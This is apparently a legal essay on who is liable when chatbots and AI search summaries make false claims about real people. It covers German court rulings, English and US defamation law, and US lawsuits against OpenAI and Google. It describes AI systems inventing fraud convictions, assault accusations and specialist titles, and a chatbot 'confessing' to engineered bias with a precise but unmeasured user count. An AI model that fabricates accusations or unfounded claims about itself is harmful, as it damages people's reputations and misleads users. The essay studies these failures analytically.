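A search engine operator interferes directly if it adopts other people's content as its own, and indirectly if it merely makes their pages findable. It adopts the content if a sensible average user, looking at everything on the screen, would think that it had taken responsibility for it, and courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that it has. LG München I nevertheless treated the overviews as Google's own statements. They answered the query in their own words and under their own headings, with a summary, a list of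 the features of the alleged scam, and advice on what to do, rather than listing links or short extracts. The judges gave even more weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publisher with the dubious business, and the law firm's article did not mention the publisher.

These arguments show that the publishers of the linked pages did not make the statements, but they do not show that Google did, since the statements might have been nobody's. LG München I attributed them to Google because of its control over the service. The court reasoned that Google introduced the AI, offers it to users, and alone has influence over the service and its algorithms, so it must accept the results as its own.

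### Why the rules for hosts and search engines did not apply

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, and that as a search engine it did not have to act until someone showed it an obvious infringement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, a company that stores information supplied by its users is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it does know. Even when this protection applies, a court can order the company to end an infringement.

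German judges have given search engines comparable protection. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held that a search engine does not have to act until it receives a specific complaint about an infringement that is clear at first glance. According to LG München I, the Federal Court reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, that a general duty to check pages in advance would threaten the search engines' existence, and that the operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote those pages and so cannot investigate what they wrote.

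The Munich judges found that none of this applied to AI overviews. Links alone let people cope with the flood of data, so an overview is convenient but not necessary. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it draws on. Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence. Comparing the overview with the linked pages would have caught the mistakes about the publisher, because those pages did not support them. It would not catch a falsehood copied accurately from a page, which is the case the older protection was designed for.

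Autocomplete is a more awkward precedent for this view. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is in principle responsible for the search terms it suggests, because its own program forms the combinations of words, but that the operator can be liable only after it learns of a possible infringement. LG München I distinguished the case on the ground that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. Although that is a real difference in what the user sees, the company's own program produced the words in both cases, and the Federal Court still thought it too much to hold the company liable for autocomplete suggestions from the moment they appeared.

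The Munich judges seem to have seen the difficulty. They conceded that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but pointed out that the publisher had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. A higher court could therefore uphold the order without deciding whether Google was liable before the first complaint. The judges refused to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements. They reasoned that victims of an invented claim could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who never made the claim, and under such a limit could not make Google act unless the falsehood was obvious at first glance. It is usually not obvious whether a company is connected with a similarly named business.

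LG München I concluded that Google was a direct interferer and could not use either protection. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links themselves.

### A statement without a conviction

LG München I applied the ordinary German rule that a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take it to mean. Neither the speaker's intention nor the reading of the person it describes is decisive, so the judges did not have to decide what Google or its software had meant. Grice's account of meaning, which depends on the speaker's intentions, would have made the case much harder. The German rule developed around human speakers, but it suits machine-written text because a court can apply it without knowing what the speaker intended.

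German law separates statements of fact, which a court can test against evidence, from opinions, which the constitution protects even when they are groundless. The judges classed the remark that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, so they had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. They gave Google's side little weight. An algorithm had generated the text, so it did not express anyone's belief, and offering AI search was mainly a business activity. The opinion also rested on a false fact, the supposed link with the other business.

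LG München I thus counted the same text as Google's statement when the publisher attacked it but hardly as Google's opinion when Google defended it. This is consistent if a company can assert something that nobody in it believes, as the bank did with its forecast. Liability for a false statement protects the person it is about, whereas freedom of opinion exists largely for people who have opinions. One weakness in the reasoning is that many corporate press releases also express no one's conviction, yet companies can still invoke freedom of expression for them. The court accepted that Google could invoke it too, but gave it less weight.

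The publisher won only in part. Google had to show that claims damaging to the publisher's reputation were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. But the overviews had also linked the publisher with a debt-collection company. Working with a debt collector is not damaging in itself, so the publisher had to show that this claim was false, and its sworn statement did not mention it. The publisher also wanted to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. LG München I refused because neither overview contained that sentence. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves. The two claimants had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

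This was an interim order, made on provisional evidence before any full trial. Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable When* (2026), and there is no sign yet of a decision. In German interim proceedings, the higher regional court is the last court of appeal, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the publisher's complaint only after a full lawsuit.

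### The clinic with two invented specialists

Two weeks before the Munich judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case that looks much more like the homeowner's. Aesthetify, a company that offers Botox and similar treatments, ran a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions and book appointments. Its managing directors, who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, are both doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. According to the law firm Härting, the chatbot confirmed that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and in reply to further questions called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist in Germany.

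A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter, and the company switched the chatbot off at once. Before bringing it back, Aesthetify added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "specialist" and a filter that removed the word from replies. The company admitted the mistake but would not sign a binding promise not to repeat it, so the association sued under the law against unfair competition, which forbids misleading statements about a trader's qualifications.

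Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot was an autonomous system that worked by statistical probability. It said that no human had decided on any particular answer, and that nobody could tell whether the error came from the question, the training data or a missing safeguard. It also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only texts from Aesthetify's website, and that those texts contained nothing false about the two doctors.

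The judges accepted that no one had decided on the individual answers, but held that this made no difference because a company can act through a machine. The Federal Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 that a business acts when its software assembles a contract from a customer's entries, even if no employee looks at the document. Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could set limits on its answers. It showed this after the complaint, when it easily stopped the false answers with the instruction and the filter. Härting summarises the principle as attribution through sufficient influence, and stresses that the court refused to treat the AI as a third party. Aesthetify was liable for its own breach, so the court did not need to ask whether it had properly supervised someone else.

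A repair made after the event can be unfair evidence, since a court may conclude that a precaution was obvious beforehand because it was easy afterwards. American federal courts exclude such repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging them, but admit them to prove that a defendant had control if the defendant disputes this. The Hamm judges used the filter mainly as evidence of control. They added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules on duties to check. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and installed its safeguards before the launch. The judges left open whether the result would be the same if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted question.

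DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which an airline also argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a third party. It suggests that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots tell visitors to their websites. A California statute, AB 316 (2025), bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A court in Hangzhou differed on one point, refusing to treat a chatbot's promise of compensation as a promise by the company behind it.

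The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which does not yet appear to have ruled on whether a chatbot's answers are its operator's conduct.

### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result in September 2025, in a case about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posts replies through its own account on the social network X. Heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers financed Campact, a German campaigning association. LG Hamburg (2025) issued an interim order against the company that ran the account, on the ground that the company had made the statements its own by presenting them there. The judges expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

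A Frankfurt court had considered an AI Overview two weeks earlier. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno's post on an Oxford law blog, describes the decision as accepting liability in principle on competition grounds. The decision is weak support for the view that the company speaks, because the applicant, a doctors' association, lost, and a dominant company can abuse its position without asserting anything.

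Vetrugno sees the Munich, Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt decisions as converging, but a Berlin ruling fits less well. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's request for an order against Google. When asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, Google's AI features had named cheap imitations and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trade marks. The judges disagreed, because under EU trade mark law a business uses a mark only if it has control over the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. In their view, Google did not steer the text and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

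The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds the two rulings compatible. It notes that the Berlin texts largely kept to what the search results contained and linked to them for support, while the Munich overviews added claims of their own. The legal tests also differ, since a company can make a statement about a perfume without advertising it as its own product. Even so, the Munich judges relied on Google's influence over its algorithms, while the Berlin judges denied that Google steers the text. Both descriptions are accurate, because Google sets the rules for generating the text but nobody there chooses the sentences.

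### Authorship, control or policy

Vetrugno reads the Munich judgment as a finding of authorship combined with control. Authorship explains why the judges cared so much that the claims appeared in no source. But nobody at Google composed the overviews, and calling the program's words Google's "own words" assumes what the argument has to prove. The argument is better at ruling out other authors. If an overview had accurately repeated a newspaper's libel, the publisher could have pursued the newspaper, but an invented claim has no earlier author to pursue. In the homeowner's case, there may not even have been a source page. Authorship still doesn't help us choose between the retailer, on whose website the sentence appeared, and the developer, whose model composed it.

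Control is a stronger reason to attribute a sentence to a company, and it also means that an order to stop can have some effect. But control alone does not make a company the speaker. Google can remove a link from its results and a social network can delete a post, yet neither becomes the speaker by having that power. Control was enough in Hamm because the company was not passing on a third party's statement. It was also easy to exercise there, since Aesthetify could block one word, whereas the retailer cannot list every builder whose name a customer might type. The retailer could still have its chatbot decline all questions about named people, though customers would lose some helpful answers.

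The remaining Munich arguments are that victims need someone to turn to and that the internet would still work without overviews. These are good policy reasons to hold Google liable, but they would be equally good if nobody had asserted anything, and they could also support liability for carelessness or for a defective product. Nickel openly accepts this by proposing that law or convention assign the speech to someone. If policy were the only reason to say "the company spoke", the phrase would mean little more than that the company is liable without fault.

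The proxy account adds a reason that does not depend on the result. A business that gives a chatbot the job of answering its customers has invited them to treat the answers as its own. This reason is strongest in a case like Hamm, where the chatbot spoke for the clinic about the clinic's own doctors. It applies nearly as well to the sentence about the roof, because the retailer sells tanks and was advising a customer on how to use one. Google offers answers about anyone and anything, so its invitation is broader and vaguer, and the Munich order has to rely more on policy. The sentence about Orrin is closer to the Munich case. The retailer could fairly reply that it never presented itself as an authority on builders' criminal records, although that reply would be stronger if its chatbot had declined the question.

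## How defamation law came to punish mistakes, and how America changed that

To get compensation for the jobs he lost, Dale Orrin would sue for defamation, the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. In England he could win even if nobody had been careless. In the United States he would almost certainly have to prove some fault, and more serious fault if he were more prominent.

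### What the subject has to show

According to the Dallas Bar Association (2026), a defamation claim first requires that someone publish a false and defamatory statement of fact to a third party. A message to a single reader counts as publication. Readers must also be able to tell whom the statement is about. Lawyers call written defamation libel and spoken defamation slander.

The sentence about Orrin seems to qualify. A fraud conviction is a fact anyone can check, the sentence names him, and the homeowner read it. If Orrin had typed the question himself and shown nobody the answer, he would have no claim, however much it upset him. A reply that called him overpriced would probably be an opinion.

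None of these requirements concerns what the publisher knew or wanted. The claimant did not have to prove either at common law, the judge-made law that most American states inherited from England.

### Artemus Jones and Mrs Cassidy

The leading case is *Hulton & Co. v. Jones*, which the House of Lords decided in 1909. An English newspaper, the Sunday Chronicle, had printed a comic article about a motor race at Dieppe. The case note *Hulton and Co v Jones* quotes the article's description of Artemus Jones, a churchwarden at Peckham, seen with "a woman who is not his wife". The newspaper meant him to be fictitious, but there was a real Artemus Jones, a barrister in North Wales who was not a churchwarden. People who knew him testified that they thought the article was about him. He accepted that the writer and the editor had not known he existed, even though he had once written signed articles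 for the same paper. A jury awarded him £1,750, and the newspaper lost both its appeals.

Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, held that libel consists in using language that people who know the circumstances would reasonably think defamatory of the claimant. It is no defence that the defendant intended something else "in his own breast", or honestly and reasonably believed the statement was true. The trial judge had asked the jury whether sensible readers would take Jones for an imaginary type, like Dickens's Mr Pecksniff, and the House of Lords approved the question. Carelessness still affected the damages. Loreburn thought them high but let them stand, partly because the jury could have found some recklessness in the newspaper's forgetting that Jones had written for it.

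The contrast with fraud, where an honest belief defeats the claim under *Derry v Peek*, makes some sense. Sir Henry Peek chose to rely on a prospectus, whereas Jones had no part in the exchange between the newspaper and its readers and could not protect himself.

*Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929) went further, because the newspaper did not mention the claimant. According to Quimbee's *Cassidy v. Daily Mirror Newspapers, Ltd*, a racehorse owner who claimed to be a general in the Mexican army posed for a photographer with a woman and said they were engaged. The Daily Mirror printed the picture with a caption announcing the engagement. His wife sued because acquaintances who saw the caption concluded that she had only been pretending to be married to him, and she won. The case note *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* quotes Lord Justice Scrutton's view that a man is liable for the reasonable inferences from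 his words, "whether he foresaw them or not."

Under these principles, Orrin would not have to show that anyone meant to accuse him, or even knew his name. The test is how readers understood the words, as it is under the German rule on meaning.

### For and against liability without fault

Loreburn's reason for the rule was that a publisher who means no harm has "none the less injured the plaintiff". Justice Byron White of the U.S. Supreme Court later argued that a publisher is never really without fault, because nobody required him to publish the falsehood. This argument applies quite well to the retailer, which did not have to let its chatbot answer questions about named builders. The publisher is also usually the only party who can check a statement before it goes out.

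The main objection to strict liability is that people who must guarantee every fact will keep quiet about true things they can't prove. It can also require the impossible. No editor could check every name in a comic sketch against every barrister in Wales, and an editor could not have known from the Cassidy caption that the man had a wife.

English law has met these objections mostly with exceptions. In *Emmens v Pottle* (1885) the Court of Appeal excused newspaper vendors who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the paper they sold contained a libel. The Defamation Act 1996 put this defence of innocent dissemination into statute. It covers people who were not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to think they were helping to spread a libel. A retailer whose chatbot runs on another company's model might try to use the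 defence, but it would first have to persuade a court that it was not the publisher of the chatbot's answers.

The same Act lets a publisher who has made a mistake offer amends, meaning a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant accepts, the lawsuit ends. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was about the claimant and was both false and defamatory. Courts have read that exception narrowly, so a publisher who was merely careless can still use the defence. Under this Act, the Sunday Chronicle could have used the defence against Jones.

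Since the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must also show that the statement caused serious harm to his reputation or was likely to. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect as well as on its wording. A falsehood that one indifferent user reads would probably fail the test, but Orrin can point to customers who dropped him. None of these reforms requires him to prove fault.

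### The American turn

Alabama still applied the old rule in full when the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) went to trial. In March 1960 civil rights campaigners had paid about $4,800 for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. It accused "Southern violators" of bombing Martin Luther King's home, and said that armed police had ringed a college campus in Montgomery and that the dining hall had been padlocked. Several details were wrong. Police had gone to the campus in large numbers but never ringed it, and nobody had padlocked the dining hall. King had been arrested four times, not seven, and the students had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee". Nobody at the newspaper had checked the text against the stories in its own files.

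L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him. Like Jones, he argued that readers would think it referred to him. Under Alabama law the newspaper's only real defence was that the advertisement was true in every detail, and the jury could presume damage. Sullivan offered no proof of financial loss, and none of his witnesses said they had believed the accusations against him. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for.

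The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the test does not require spite. The justices feared that critics who had to guarantee every fact would hold back true criticism as well. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures, such as a famous football coach.

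The U.S. Supreme Court then defined recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read on television a union member's sworn statement that the union's president had given money to a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson. The accusation was false. Louisiana's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he had no personal knowledge of Thompson's activities, relied on a single source and had not checked with others at the union office. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the claimant must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, not merely that a reasonably prudent man would have investigated first or not published it.

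The Court conceded that this might seem to put "a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who doesn't check a story may have no reason to doubt it. It answered in part that courts need not believe a defendant who swears he acted in good faith. They may infer recklessness if he made the story up, took it from an anonymous telephone call, or printed something so improbable that only a reckless man would circulate it. Justice Fortas, dissenting, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check and that the majority was licensing "shotgun attacks on public officials".

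### Private people and presumed damages

Elmer Gertz, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), was more like Orrin. He was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society called Gertz a Communist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that he was a private person, noting that none of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

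The Court ruled that states may choose their own standard for defamation of private people, provided they do not impose liability without fault. In practice, the minimum is negligence. The justices reasoned that private people have less chance than politicians to reply in public and have not volunteered for public scrutiny. They held that a careless error has no constitutional value, but thought that some errors are inevitable in free debate and that the law must protect some falsehood "to protect speech that matters."

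*Gertz* also limited damages. The common law let juries presume that a libel had caused harm and award large sums without evidence of it. The Court barred presumed and punitive damages unless the claimant proves actual malice. A claimant who cannot prove it can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and lost standing in the community as well as lost income.

The justices left open what should happen when a reasonably prudent editor would not see from a statement's content that it could damage anyone, as with the Cassidy caption. An editor would plainly see the danger in a statement that someone was convicted of fraud, but only by reading it before it goes out.

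The Supreme Court relaxed *Gertz* for private matters in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, after a teenager it employed misread the court filings. The Court upheld presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not concern a public issue. Orrin would cite this case, which also involves a false report about a builder to a handful of readers. The retailer would answer that crime is a matter of public concern.

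| Who is suing | Fault to prove | Damages available |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice, by clear and convincing proof | Presumed and punitive damages possible |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Proven injury only, unless he also shows actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Usually negligence under state law | Presumed and punitive damages possible without actual malice |

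These categories still decide large cases. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded the former college basketball player Kai Spears $9.25 million against the New York Times, which wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. Kennedy's *Times v. Sullivan* uses the verdict to explain why it matters whether a claimant is a public or a private figure. Two months earlier, in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the actual malice rule. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented and argued that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history (Thomas, 2026).

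### Fault in text that nobody read

American courts thus ask what a publisher knew, doubted or neglected. Since nobody at the retailer or the developer saw the sentence about Orrin, a senator in his place would probably lose against a company that had received no complaint. The exception for made-up stories is hard to apply here. A court can disbelieve a reporter who invents a conviction and pleads good faith, because he knows he invented it, but no person knew that the chatbot had invented Orrin's. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes a case in which a Georgia judge ruled that the claimant had shown neither negligence nor actual malice.

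The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks a company's general knowledge that some answers will be false is not enough for actual malice. That seems right, since every newspaper editor also knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong. The question is less clear when errors are concentrated in one kind of answer. In many of his 2023 tests, Volokh found that most of the quotations a chatbot attributed to real people or sources were incorrect. A company that knew this about its product would know that any particular quotation was probably false, which comes close to the serious doubts that *St. Amant* requires.

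Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, looked for fault in two other places. One is the company's response to a complaint. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft section on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considers what could happen if a person told the company that its chatbot kept reporting a conviction that does not exist. An employee could look for the case and, if they found none, add the claim to a list that a filter checks before each reply goes out. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences, but Volokh asks only for reasonable steps. A company that did nothing would be knowingly or recklessly repeating a falsehood, so even a senator could win a libel suit against it. Volokh would not require the company to investigate if a credible source made the accusation and the subject merely disputed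 it.

He answers the objection that no employee wrote the text by comparing the company to a bookshop, which doesn't write its books but may be liable for selling one after learning that it contains a libel. However, Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not settled whether even a human author who innocently posts a falsehood online must remove it after learning of the error. The case against a chatbot company may be simpler, because each reply is a new statement rather than an old one left online.

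Notice would have done little for Orrin, who lost his customers before he could complain. For a first falsehood, Volokh borrows a test from product liability law and asks whether there was a reasonable alternative design that the company should have used. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, another part of the draft, suggests dropping quotation marks if the program cannot verify quotations, and having it recheck any reply that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for details. A program that can catch an error when asked a second question could perhaps check for it before replying to the first. Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's long technical report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech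 and advice on violence but did not mention libel or reputation.

The design approach suits text that no one has read, because it examines decisions that people did make. A jury could ask why the retailer let its chatbot answer questions about criminal records without a source to consult. But Volokh concedes that lay judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, likewise expect liability to depend on technical details of design, and see many obstacles to holding companies liable.

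More recent proposals build on the same ideas. *Defamation by AI*, a 2026 preprint, proposes to "redistribute" actual malice by having courts examine the state of mind of the people behind an output instead of the algorithm. This would preserve the *Sullivan* rule, but it would not help if none of those people had heard of the claim. It would probably help most after a complaint or a warning from internal tests. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, would make liability depend on several conditions, including concrete harm and an unreasonable failure to act after notice. That would give companies certainty but disadvantage people in Orrin's position, whose losses come before the company is notified.

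Proving loss may be harder than proving fault. John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, largely agrees with him but contrasts two private claimants. One can prove that an employer turned her down after reading a chatbot's false claim about her. The other learns from a friend that a certain question produces a libel about him, but doesn't know who else has asked it. The second will struggle to prove causation and damage. Goldberg worries more about too little liability than too much. In *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, Volokh suggests that a claimant could subpoena the company's logs to find other users who saw the statement. He adds that most states hold the original publisher liable for repetition it could have foreseen. Orrin would need that rule, because two of the three customers he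 lost heard about the conviction from the homeowner.

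## Defamation suits in North America over AI output

American courts have started to apply these rules to text that no person wrote. Eugene Volokh counted nine such suits by June 2026 in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Most concern invented accusations. One, *Battle v. Microsoft*, concerns software that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. The two newest concern AI summaries that overstated the allegations in real documents, a complaint newspapers have often faced. The Daily Record (2025) reported in November that no claimant had yet won. Rulings since then in the best-known cases have been preliminary.

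### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights and was a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. The summary contained a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was wrong.

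Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes much of her order in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

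Cason first held that the summary did not communicate "actual facts" about Walters. She asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings about it, and knew that the lawsuit began after the model's training data ended. A reasonable person who knew all this would have checked before believing the accusation. Cason added that Riehl did not in fact believe the accusation, which in her view meant that it was not defamatory. This reasoning would be hard to apply to Dale Orrin's case, because the homeowner had a one-line warning but no experience of the chatbot making things up, and she believed what she read.

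Cason also found no evidence of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT when it knew the program would produce false statements. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Under Walters's theory, a company that released a language model would be liable for every error, however hard it had worked to prevent errors. Cason said this would be strict liability, not negligence.

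Her argument defeats the claim Walters made, but it leaves room for a narrower one. A car maker isn't careless just because it knows some of its brakes will fail, but it may well be if a cheap inspection would have caught the bad ones. Similarly, Walters could have argued that ChatGPT should have declined to summarise a lawsuit filed after its training data ended, and called an expert to testify that this was feasible. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, or that OpenAI fell short of it.

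Walters was also a public figure, with an audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour of his programme, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce false output, and Walters did not rebut him. Nor did Walters show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular answer would be false. Goldman points out on his blog that measuring care by industry practice favours OpenAI, because it largely sets that practice. Cason's reasoning on malice may also be weaker against a claimant who has complained, because general efforts to reduce errors help show that a company cared about accuracy, but not that it didn't know about a particular falsehood.

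Finally, Walters conceded at his deposition that the summary had caused him no actual damage, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages. Goldman thought the claim so weak that courts could learn only a little from it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 over an image he found on X containing text from a Meta chatbot. The text falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He dropped the case in August, before Meta formally answered it. Under their settlement, Meta took him on as an adviser on its AI, according to *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Meta would not disclose the other terms or say whether it paid him,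 and no court ruled on the claim.

Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in October 2025, has gone further. It concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true. It told the court that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to produce them and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled", according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

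On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks whether it is possible, rather than probable, that he will win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that. None of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

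Google argued first that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the 22 statements. He will lose if no one else did. He had alleged that his children and colleagues received them, and that two people he did not name had approached him about false claims they had got from Google's AI. Adams thought this enough for now, though she warned that he might struggle to prove it later. His lawyer conceded that finding the two people would probably be a problem.

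Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that Cason had ruled on evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen and what he thought of the answer, whereas nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw. She also disagreed on a point of law. In Delaware a claimant must show that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, but need not show that the reader believed it. A sceptical reader like Riehl would therefore weaken a claim less there, although his scepticism would still make it hard to prove any loss.

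The second argument was about actual malice, since both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure. He had complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, after Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him on the day of the first post, but wrote the following February that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received his letters in July and August 2025, and all 22 statements came after that. A Google spokesman told the New York Times that most of Starbuck's claims dated from 2023 and that the company had dealt with them then, which doesn't explain output from the autumn of 2025.

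This history fits Volokh's argument about ignored complaints, and in a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy he wrote that it might be enough to show actual malice. Starbuck would still have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew about the false statements. Adams accepted that the legal department might be among them, but she had not seen the letters, and their contents could matter a great deal. Google could not have learned from a letter about invented assault accusations that its chatbot would invent a shooting two months later. But such a letter might give Google reason to distrust any claim by the chatbot that Starbuck had committed a crime, and to block such answers altogether.

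On damages, Adams held that Starbuck had sufficiently alleged emotional distress by describing his fear that someone would attack him or his family. The case can now go to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. Starbuck could still lose, as Walters did sixteen months after he too survived a motion to dismiss.

### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a program he accused of constant falsehood, and that he had manipulated it into confessing. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery. She thought it possible that the AI had examined its own programming, found that Google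 had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately.

The confession seems to be very weak evidence. A language model generates a sentence about its own design the same way it generates a sentence about a shooting. If Google had put an instruction to disparage conservatives in the text that accompanies each conversation, the model could repeat it, but an executive's private dislike of Starbuck would not be in that text. Models can also be wrong about themselves, as Claude apparently was about its cosine calculation.

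The number of users is no more reliable. To count them, the program would have needed access to Google's usage records and some way of telling which statements about Starbuck were false. A model can generate an exact number as easily as a round one, so the figure's exactness is not evidence that it was measured. Yet the figure helped Starbuck more than the supposed confession of bias did, because Adams used it to infer that other people had received the 22 statements. Google can check the figure against its own records.

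If the chatbot had told Starbuck that Google bore him no ill will, no judge would have accepted that as a defence. The argument that a company speaks through its chatbot doesn't help Starbuck either. A press officer can be authorised to answer customers' questions without knowing what the directors privately think. If she announced that they had plotted against a customer, a court would ask how she knew.

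An expert could test the confession by asking the chatbot the same neutrally worded question many times, about activists of different political views and about people who don't exist. If it produced a similar confession for almost any name, the confession would be worthless as evidence. If it did so only for conservatives, the pattern would need explaining, although the cause might be articles in the training data that accuse technology companies of bias. Google's internal instructions and emails would be far better evidence of what its employees intended. If they show a plan to defame Starbuck, he won't need the confession, and if they don't, the confession is unlikely to persuade a jury, so he would do better to rely on the notices.

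### Keene v. Google

James Keene's suit depends even more on notice. Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews included the claim that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. One overview cited a Wikipedia article that he says contained no such statement. He complained twice that month and again after a further statement on 27 June. He says Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error in its AI.

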